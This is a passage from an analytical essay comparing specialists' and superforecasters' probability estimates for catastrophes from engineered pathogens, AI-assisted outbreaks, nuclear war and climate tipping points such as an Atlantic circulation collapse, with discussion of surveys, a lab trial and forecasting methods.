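| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed less about the probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens than about one from AI, for which the specialists' median was nearly six times the superforecasters'. But their medians for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, differed by a factor of 100 for engineered pathogens, compared with eight for AI. The disagreement about engineered pathogens was therefore mostly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median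 for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that probability, which is about one in three for the specialists and one in 80 for the superforecasters.

With seven specialists, the median is one person's answer, the fourth highest. The specialists were probably also more worried than most people in their field, because the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Eight of the 14 biorisk specialists who started the tournament were graduate students.

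The specialists' higher totals did not come from the specific routes to disaster the tournament asked about. The specialists expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050 than the superforecasters did. For biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people, their median forecast was zero, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19 such attacks. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to the individual routes, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

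Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For an engineered pathogen, the specialists' median was 10.25% and the superforecasters' was 4%. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, about one superforecaster in ten gave a figure as high as the specialists' median.

For natural pathogens, the forecasters could use history as a reference class. The teams most often put the past rate at 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies a chance of more than 20% by 2100. Both groups' final forecasts were far lower, at 3.63% for the superforecasters and 8.14% for the specialists, mainly because they thought modern medicine had reduced the danger. The superforecasters, who are generalists, moved further from the historical estimate than the specialists did.

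### Outbreaks assisted by language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is about a nearer and smaller danger. The institute, which had also run the tournament, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if language models reached various levels of biological skill by early 2026.

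The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting experiments. The institute found similar results among the generalists. In a scenario where AI helped many non-experts with dangerous laboratory work, the experts' median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies added safeguards and suppliers of genetic material had to screen their customers and orders.

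The groups may have agreed more than in the tournament because the question was more modest, or because the institute recruited more widely, including from leading molecular biology laboratories. Both changed at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

The two groups agreed, but most of their members were wrong about AI. They expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Experts in biology are outsiders to AI development, so their knowledge of viruses did little to help them predict when a language model could do this.

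This mistake also affects the 0.3%. If someone thinks the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, they can't give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the capability had arrived, a consistent forecaster should have moved towards 1.5%, unless they concluded from the result that the test was a poor guide to danger. But in the institute's next survey, after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%, though the sample was different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader.

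### The laboratory trial

In that later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial. The trial tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 language models. The table shows the percentage of novices who completed all three main tasks and the median forecasts.

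| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know this work best, and if tacit knowledge had helped them forecast, they should have known how hard the work is for a beginner. Their forecasts were instead the furthest from the trial's result, perhaps because skilled people forget how much they had to learn. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance. The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about five successes in one arm and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. Newer models are also more capable than those tested.

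The forecasters had thus underestimated how soon AI would succeed on a written test, and had expected too early that it would help beginners with laboratory work. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 who had predicted the trial best included ten superforecasters and no virologists, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

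Individuals disagreed far more than these medians suggest. In the original survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

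## Nuclear war: weapons-policy specialists and generalist forecasters

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so people who forecast nuclear war have even less experience to learn from than people who forecast pandemics. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) observes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

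*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. It asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the public.

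### Who answered, and how far they disagreed

The organisers emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met the requirement of five years in nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Most of the 110 who took part worked at universities or think tanks, so these insiders mostly study the danger rather than command the weapons. Very few came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. Participants with government affiliations tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy groups higher ones, which fits the incentive and selection explanations, but these differences could be due to chance.

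The middle half of the specialists gave probabilities between 1% and 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 0.15% and 2.3%. About a quarter of the specialists therefore gave a probability no higher than the typical superforecaster's. The two ranges are similarly wide in relative terms, with the top about 18 times the bottom for the specialists and 15 times for the superforecasters. People within each group disagreed by far more than the fivefold gap between the medians.

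The survey also asked everyone to predict the specialists' median, and the superforecasters did this more accurately than the specialists did. The superforecasters' lower numbers were therefore not due to being unaware of what specialists thought.

### Annual rates, and the 2022 tournament

If the annual probability of a catastrophe is a constant f, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Over the nearly 21 years from the survey to 2045, the specialists' 5% works out at about 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400, and the superforecasters' 1% at about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000. The table compares these rates with the medians from the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

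| Nuclear weapons kill | By | Specialists | Superforecasters | Annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity (2022) | 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.11% and 0.06% |
| | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.12% and 0.06% |
| | 2100 | 8% | 4% | 0.11% and 0.05% |
| More than 10 million people (2024) | 2045 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% and 0.05% |

In the tournament, the specialists' estimates were about twice the superforecasters' at every horizon. The gap was much wider in the 2024 survey, which used a lower death toll as its threshold for a catastrophe. The specialists' annual rate for this smaller catastrophe was more than double their rate in the tournament, but the superforecasters' rate was the same in both.

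That is odd, because 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. Any war that killed 800 million would also pass the 10 million threshold, so the smaller catastrophe should be more likely. Superforecasters may think that almost any nuclear catastrophe would be enormous, or they may not have paid much attention to the number of deaths in the question. But different people took part in the two studies, and the tournament had only 12 nuclear specialists, so the change in definition may not explain the wider gap.

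### Conflicts, reasons and policies

Participants in the 2024 survey thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They assigned nearly as much of the risk to each of the other conflicts in the survey, which were between China and the United States, on the Korean peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran. Specialists who chose to answer detailed questions about Korea gave it a median of 28% of the total risk, while the other specialists gave it a median of 20%. Those who chose Korea may have known something the others did not, or may have chosen it because it already worried them.

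Both groups also estimated the probability of events that might lead to a catastrophe.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 people in a year | 20% | 6.5% |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States does so | 5% | 1.8% |
| A state deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 0.5% |
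| A state launches one because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A weapon explodes by accident, without orders | 1% | 0.05% |

The groups disagreed most about the likelihood of mistakes, by a factor of 13 for false alarms and 20 for accidental explosions, but this explains little of the gap between their overall estimates. After a launch based on a false alarm, the median specialist would triple their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, to about 15%. Multiplying 15% by the 1.3% chance of such a launch gives about 0.2 percentage points of the specialists' 5%. An accidental explosion would not change the median forecast in either group.

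People who gave low estimates argued that the threat of retaliation deters rational leaders and that safeguards against accidents have improved. Many also thought that killing 10 million people would take an extended attack on large cities, which they considered much less likely than a limited strike. People who gave high estimates pointed to wars and rivalries involving nuclear powers, the collapse of arms control treaties, and new technologies that could cause misunderstandings. One-third of the specialists and about a quarter of the superforecasters called deterrence inherently fragile, a difference that could be due to chance.

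The two groups favoured the same policies. Both expected the largest benefit from a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median specialist thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. They expected the second-largest benefit from reviews in which each state would look for ways its own systems could cause an unintended launch, with reductions of 20% and 10%. Specialists expected a package of six policies to halve the risk, and superforecasters expected it to cut the risk by 42%. A government could therefore use either group's advice to choose between these policies, but its choice of group would matter when deciding how much to spend, because the median reduction from the whole package was 2 percentage points among specialists and 0.3 among superforecasters.

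### Escalation one step at a time

Asking about one crisis at a time might have reduced the disagreement, since everyone would be judging the same situation. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that did this with 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. They met in three workshops, on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people.

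Participants estimated the probability that each crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next. The thresholds were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants could also allow for a crisis that skipped a threshold. They discussed their reasoning but kept their numbers private so that no one's estimate would influence a colleague.

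The researchers found very wide disagreement. They attributed it mainly to different beliefs about how escalation works, including which routes are most likely and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear strike.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also turn modest disagreements into large ones. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 50% chance puts the probability of an attack on an American state at about 3%. Someone who gives each step a 20% chance puts it at about 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower, although the two differ by only a factor of 2.5 on each step.

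Generalists can disagree even more. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would be killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### What decades without nuclear war can show

Many participants in the 2024 survey justified a low estimate by pointing out that there had been no nuclear war for almost 79 years. At the 95% confidence level, that record rules out only annual risks above about 1 in 26. To justify a lower estimate with no other evidence, a forecaster has to assume something about the risk before looking at the record.

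Laplace's rule of succession makes the simplest starting assumption, that every annual risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 79 years without a catastrophe, it gives a risk of 1 in 81 for the next year and about 21% by 2045. The 21% figure is about four times the specialists' median and 20 times the superforecasters'. Both groups must therefore have relied heavily on other reasons for thinking nuclear war unlikely, such as deterrence.

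The record is also weak evidence about which group is right. The chance of 79 years without a catastrophe is 82% at the specialists' annual rate and 96% at the superforecasters' rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the superforecasters' rate a probability of 54%.

Forecasters can get very different answers by choosing different starting assumptions. The nuclear specialist Peter Scoblic gave his own odds of nuclear war to find out where he disagreed with generalist forecasters. In the discussion that followed, he and Josh Rosenberg, a member of Tetlock's research team, objected to assuming that all the outcomes on a list are equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability that nuclear use in Ukraine leads to a wider war is one-half if the forecaster lists only "contained" and "not contained", but one-sixth if the forecaster divides containment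 into five cases, such as containment on one battlefield or in one region.

Near misses seem to offer more evidence, but as with the Shuttle, how much they offer depends on what people count. One participant in the 2024 survey counted 20-odd close calls since the 1950s and gave an estimate below 1%, because none had led to war. Twenty close calls in 79 years is about one every four years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk would be 0.25%, the specialists' rate. If each had a 1 in 500 chance, it would be 0.05%, the superforecasters' rate. Twenty close calls without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case.

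The number of close calls is uncertain because governments keep some of them secret. Another participant assumed that only half of the American and Russian close calls were known, added some for other countries, and estimated a total of one a year. This person expected one of them to cause a catastrophe in about 20 years and gave the risk as 5%. But that is the risk per year, which would make the risk by 2045 about 65%. The participant's answer for the whole period was below 10%.

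Survivorship also complicates the count. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people looking back will always find that humanity survived. Some philosophers conclude that past survival is no evidence of a low risk of extinction, while others reject this argument. The argument makes little difference to the 2024 question, because a war that killed 10 million people would have left more than 99% of humanity alive to record it.

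### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

A record of accurate forecasts over decades would be a better reason to trust one group over the other, but hardly anyone has one. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored a rare set of forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts were for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, so the last came due in 2022.

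Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers classed people as specialists if they had worked on the topic. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with nine specialists in border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. Average errors in the table are Brier scores, where lower is better.

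| | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability for changes that happened within 25 years | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average probability for changes that did not | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Average error at 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation specialists gave higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test weapons and lower ones to those that did not. They also overestimated proliferation less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their field look important. When the specialists gave a country a better than even chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

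Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, possibly because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that breaks up a country. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. This reasoning could be put into words, but the researchers judged that specialists widely shared it and outsiders did not.

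The result for proliferation rests on only those three countries. The researchers' statistical test also treated the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for the same country as separate evidence, which makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is. Participants had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the three countries that tested weapons, and when they added others that had worried governments in 1997. But the study compared them with educated generalists, not superforecasters, and it tested predictions about which countries would build nuclear weapons, not whether any country would use them.

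The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which the question defined as the use of even one nuclear weapon in combat against a real target. The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. The specialists were therefore less worried than the generalists, the opposite of the pattern in 2024. For the next 50 years the two groups nearly agreed, at 29% and 30%.

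The specialists scored better because their estimates were lower and no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk over those 25 years was a billion times smaller than 5% a year, or was 5% and the world was lucky. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a war is 28%. The researchers also calculated that a war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average error of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

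## Climate tipping points: climate scientists, economists and statisticians

Climate change could cause a catastrophe in two stages. First, warming sets off a large physical change, which climate scientists study. Then that change damages harvests, cities and trade, which economists try to measure. The economic surveys therefore define "catastrophe" as the loss of at least a quarter of world output, while in the dispute about the Atlantic Ocean it means the shutdown of a system of currents.

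Many of the physical changes that worry climate scientists involve a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a little more warming pushes part of the climate into a different state. The change may then continue even if the warming stops.

### How fresh water could stop an ocean current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the seas around Greenland and Norway, the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks, and flows back south at depth. Winds over the Southern Ocean help draw it back up. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) warn in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* that a shutdown would threaten the monsoons of West Africa and India as well as western Europe's mild climate.

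The circulation is vulnerable because it depends on the salt it carries north. Rain and melting ice dilute the northern water, which makes it lighter and less likely to sink. The current counteracts this by bringing salt from the south. If extra fresh water slows the current, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher still, and the current slows further.

The oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced this feedback to a few lines of algebra in 1961. In a simplified version, the current's strength is q = 1 − s, where s is the difference in saltiness that holds it back. Fresh water increases s at a rate F, and the current reduces s at a rate q × s. The two rates balance when q = ½(1 + √(1 − 4F)). The current recovers from a small disturbance at a rate √(1 − 4F).

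| Fresh water, F | Strength of the current | Speed of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Above 0.25 the equation has no solution and the strong current collapses. The current still has half its original strength at that point, so its strength alone is a poor warning of collapse. The speed at which it recovers from small disturbances is a better guide, because it falls to zero at that point. The real ocean also has winds, eddies and several places where water sinks, and oceanographers disagree about how closely it follows Stommel's model.

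### Nordhaus's nineteen experts

In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, interviewed 19 people about the damage that warming might do. They were ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. According to Keen and colleagues, Nordhaus was one of the 19.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, gave experts three warming scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they estimated the loss of world output and the chance of losing at least a quarter of it. Nordhaus called the range of their estimates enormous. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, printed the individual loss estimates for two scenarios. The table gives each group's average best guess, with the averages of its low and high estimates (10th and 90th percentiles) in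 brackets.

| Loss of world output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% (5.5 to 22.0) | 38.5% (12.0 to 65.0) |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% (1.2 to 14.3) | 13.3% (3.2 to 31.8) |
| Others, mainly mainstream economists | 1.5% (−0.1 to 4.4) | 3.9% (2.0 to 12.7) |

The gap was wider still for the chance of catastrophe. Nordhaus wrote that eight mainstream economists saw about one-thirtieth of the potential for calamity that the natural scientists did. This must refer to probability, because the losses in the table differ only nine- or tenfold, though Keen and colleagues take it to mean that the scientists expected losses 30 times as large. *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2015) reports that, for 3°C of warming by 2090, the whole panel's mean probability of losing a quarter of output was 4.8% and the median 0.5%.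 Given the thirtyfold gap, the mainstream economists' average cannot have been much above 1%.

These averages come from very few people. The natural scientists' averages match the individual answers exactly if the group had two members, whose best guesses for 3°C were 21% and 5%. A third scientist refused to give figures, writing, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". The environmental economists' averages match a group of three, whose guesses were 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. One of the three most pessimistic people on the panel was therefore in the economists' group, although Keen and colleagues concluded that all three were climate scientists.

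### Who counts as an insider

Nobody on the panel was an insider to the whole question. The probability of an economic catastrophe is roughly the probability of a severe physical change multiplied by the probability that such a change would cost a quarter of world output. Suppose a climate scientist puts these at 30% and 40%, and an economist puts them at 10% and 4%. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are then 12% and 0.4%, which differ by a factor of 30. Disagreement about the physics accounts for a factor of 3, and disagreement about the economics for a factor of 10. Nordhaus's published averages do not separate the two, so we cannot tell from them whether each discipline was more pessimistic about its own subject or about the other's.

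*Economists and Ecologists* (Patt, 1997) suggests that the natural scientists concentrated on abrupt changes in physical and living systems, while the economists concentrated on people's ability to adapt. For example, the natural scientists thought of tropical diseases spreading, and the economists thought of farms in Siberia. Patt also points out that economists and ecologists discount future harm at different rates. That helps to explain why they recommend different policies, but it should not affect anyone's estimate of the probability of losing a quarter of output in 2090.

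Economists and climate scientists can each make mistakes in the other's field. Nordhaus justified leaving thresholds out of his economic model by citing a 2008 review of tipping points by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and others. He read it as finding no critical tipping point with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. But the 300 years was the time Greenland's ice would take to melt after passing its threshold, which the review put at 1–2°C. Lenton co-wrote the critique that makes this point, so he knows what the review meant, but he is not a neutral judge of Nordhaus. In Nordhaus's defence, a slow melt gives people longer to adapt, which affects the economic loss.

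Economists have also made questionable assumptions about the economy itself. In 1991 Nordhaus classed 87% of American output as negligibly affected by climate change, largely because the work happens indoors. But a factory still needs power, materials and workers who can live nearby. The assumption looks wrong to climate scientists, but they aren't trained to estimate how much output would fall.

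### Economists asked again

Howard and Sylvan surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. Of the 1,103 they contacted, 365 completed the questionnaire. Respondents predicted that 3°C of warming by 2090 would reduce world output by about 10%. They put the chance of losing a quarter or more at over 20%, which is more than four times the mean for Nordhaus's mixed panel.

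The comparison does not show that economists changed their minds. Most of the economists Nordhaus surveyed specialised in something other than the environment, whereas everyone in the later survey had published on climate. Those who replied may also have been more worried than those who did not. A few high answers can also raise a mean substantially, as the earlier survey's mean of 4.8% and median of 0.5% show. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training in economics by itself makes people complacent about climate.

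Some prominent economists reject the older damage estimates outright. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that Nordhaus's work does not properly account for extreme risk, and that nobody should pretend to know the probabilities. Fisher and Le, also economists, take the natural scientists' side in *Reflections on Climate Policy* (2014). By then, economists disagreed with each other as well as with scientists.

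### Probabilities with a lower and an upper end

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked climate specialists only about the physical stage. Their expert elicitation ran from October 2005 to April 2006 and covered five possible changes: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions in the Pacific. Of the 52 participants, 43 gave probabilities.

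The question was whether warming by 2200 would trigger each change, meaning start it or make it inevitable. The change itself could take centuries longer. Participants considered three ranges of warming above the temperature in 2000: less than 2°C, 2–4°C, and more than 4°C.

Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The researchers explained these as betting prices. Someone who would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the ice sheet tips, and would sell it only for 60 cents or more, has a lower probability of 20% and an upper probability of 60%. Someone who knows nothing would refuse every bet and answer 0 to 100%. To reach these limits, the experts first said whether the tipping point was more likely to be triggered or not, then ruled out verbal descriptions that did not fit their view, and finally gave numbers.

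Many experts used the freedom to be vague, and a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%. Even so, under the highest warming, most experts put the lower end of their ranges for Greenland and the Amazon at 50% or more. Under the lowest warming, 59% of experts put the upper end of their range for the Atlantic circulation below 10%.

The researchers then calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes, using only the participants who knew most about each.

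| Warming above 2000 | Lower bound, experts weighted equally | Lower bound, weights chosen to make it as low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

In the last column, any expert's weight could fall to zero or double. Even with the more worried half of the experts effectively ignored on each question, the lower bound for 2–4°C was still 16%. The upper bounds were close to 100% in almost every case, so they ruled out very little.

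Kriegler and colleagues compared these figures with the probability, in economic models, of losing a quarter of world output. They cite 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C, from work by Nordhaus and a co-author. The gap is large, but the first set of figures is for the start of a physical change and the second is for an economic loss. An ice sheet that takes centuries to melt might never reduce output by a quarter in any one year. The comparison suggests that economists had underestimated the chance of starting such a change, but it doesn't settle how likely the economic loss is.

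The researchers acknowledged that people worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Asking about a specific disaster can also make it seem more likely. Doubters could counter this by giving a lower probability of zero, which they did in 71% of answers for the lowest level of warming but only 10% for the highest.

### A date for the collapse

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, concluded in 2021 that the Atlantic circulation would very likely weaken this century. It had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. "Medium confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and how much scientists agree, so it does not translate into a probability.

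Two years later the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095, if emissions continued on their current course.

The Ditlevsens used observations rather than a climate model. Instruments moored across the Atlantic have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures back to 1870 as a stand-in. They took the temperature of a region south of Greenland, which the current warms, and subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. They then searched this record for the slower recovery from disturbances that Stommel's model predicts. A system that recovers slowly drifts further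 from its average, and each year's value resembles the last one more closely.

In the table of Stommel's model above, the square of the recovery speed falls in a straight line as fresh water increases. The Ditlevsens assumed that the circulation was approaching a threshold of this general kind, and that the pressure on it had grown steadily since 1924. If so, the square of the recovery speed should fall in a straight line over time. They estimated the date of collapse by extending that line to zero. A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the date is.

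| Recovery speed in 2020, compared with 1924 | Year it reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2052 |
| 60% | 2074 |
| 80% | 2191 |
| 90% | 2429 |

Small errors in the temperature record can therefore move the date by centuries. Oceanographers objected that clouds, winds and air pollution also affect temperatures south of Greenland, and that ships took fewer measurements in the nineteenth century, which changes how variable the record looks. They also doubted that such a simple equation describes the circulation. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with other temperature records and other stand-ins for the current, and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065.

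The range of 2025 to 2095 covers only the uncertainty that remains if the method's assumptions are right. This is a good reason to reject the range as a forecast, but not to ignore it. If the assumptions are right, a collapse by 2100 is almost certain. So for someone who gives them a 5% chance of being right, that possibility alone contributes nearly 5 percentage points to the probability of a collapse by then.

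### Oceanographers against oceanographers

People who know the ocean were on both sides of the dispute. In 2024, René van Westen and other ocean modellers made the circulation collapse in a detailed climate model by slowly adding fresh water over about 2,000 simulated years. They also argued that measurements in the South Atlantic show the real circulation moving towards a tipping point, though they gave no date. Many climate models misrepresent how the circulation moves fresh water there, which may make the simulated circulation too stable.

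In October 2024, 44 climate scientists, including leading specialists, wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that governments had greatly underestimated the risk of a major change in Atlantic Ocean circulation. But people sign an open letter because they agree with it, so the letter shows that some insiders are seriously concerned, not how common that concern is.

Studies published in 2025 supported both sides. Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse-gas levels or large additions of fresh water. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but survived in all of them, because Southern Ocean winds kept drawing deep water to the surface. Jens Terhaar and colleagues inferred the circulation's past strength from the heat passing between sea and air, and found no decline since the 1960s. Their result also cast doubt on using sea-surface temperature to estimate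 the circulation's strength.

Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at simulations that continued beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. These are percentages of runs from the few models that researchers had extended past 2100, so they are not probabilities for the real ocean.

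Part of the conflict comes from definitions. Baker's team counted a weak circulation sustained by southern winds as survival, whereas Drijfhout's team counted the loss of deep sinking in the north as a shutdown, even if some shallow flow remained. The dates also differ, since most of the shutdowns Drijfhout's team found were complete only after 2100. Someone could accept both results, expecting no full collapse this century but seeing a substantial chance that this century's emissions will cause a northern shutdown in the next.

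In 2025 Iceland classed a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation as a national security risk, which allowed ministries to plan for it. The government could do this before experts agreed on the probability, because it only had to believe that the probability was too high to ignore.

### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that scientists habitually soften their public warnings, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of a missed danger, so they demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. If they are right, outsiders who rely on official reports will underestimate how serious specialists believe the danger is.

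Sea level provides some of the best evidence. Howard and Sylvan note that the sea has risen at the high end of the IPCC's projections, and they cite critics who think the IPCC's search for consensus produces the lowest common denominator. Its treatment of ice sheets suggests how this can happen. According to Kriegler and colleagues, the IPCC's 2007 report discussed processes that speed up ice loss but left them out of its model-based conclusions about Greenland. The experts in the elicitation could take such processes into account, and some gave high probabilities. An assessment that leaves out processes nobody can model will tend to give low estimates, even if its authors aren't timid.

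The record for temperature is different. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but warming over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C per decade. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC also overstated a danger in its 2007 report, which wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

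A direct test would compare what the same scientists say in private and in public about the same event. The 2007 report and the elicitation come close to this, because many of the experts anonymously gave substantial probabilities while the report stated that abrupt changes were "not considered likely" this century. But the experts were estimating the chance of triggering a change by 2200, not of completing it. The IPCC also reserves "likely" for probabilities above 66%, so a scientist who privately thought the chance was 40% could have endorsed the public statement without understating the risk.

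## AI catastrophe: the 2022 tournament and the attempt to settle its disagreement

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe cannot check their older projections against what followed, as climate scientists can with temperatures, and many of them expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put AI experts and superforecasters in the same tournament and rewarded them for persuading one another. After four months of discussion, the experts' estimates of the risk were still several times higher than the superforecasters'. The institute ran a smaller study in 2023 to find out why, and in 2025 it scored the first tournament questions with known answers.

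### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The institute's publications are inconsistent about whether these were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters or the reverse. The full report on the tournament lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, and 9 in climate, for a total of 80.

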